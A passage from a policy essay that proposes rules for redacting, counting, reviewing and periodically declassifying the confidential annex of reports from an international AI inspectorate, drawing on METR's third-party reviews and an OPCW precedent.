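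If even this proved unacceptable, the agreement could let states insist on a redaction and let the reviewer disagree publicly, which would be close to METR's current terms with Anthropic. This rule is weaker, because a state that doesn't mind criticism can keep the text secret, but it is much better than a redaction nobody knows about.

### Stopping the annex from growing

Officials rarely get into trouble for classifying too much, so the annex could gradually come to contain the whole report, much as the classified share of states' submissions to the OPCW grew in 2018. The public report should therefore give the length of the annex, the number of redactions on each ground, and whether any conclusion depended on them. The count should include every redaction, unlike METR's study of four companies, which mentioned redactions only when METR considered them highly relevant to its conclusions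 about risk. METR acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret, as METR found at Anthropic. In those cases, the inspectorate could name only the affected chapter and the ground for the redaction.

The technical panel and the reviewer would be the only outsiders to read the whole annex. The governing body would choose the panel's members from several countries, including some with no large AI companies, and they would read the text in a secure room. Each year they would publish a short statement on whether the public and full reports gave a fair picture of the inspectors' work. Panel members could leak secrets or favour their own governments. A larger panel would increase the risk of leaks but reduce the risk of bias, so about ten people might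 be a reasonable compromise.

Every three years the reviewer would check each passage in the annex and release what was no longer sensitive. Details of a weakness that inspectors had fixed could usually be released at the first check, but a training method might have to stay secret for as long as the agreement lasted.
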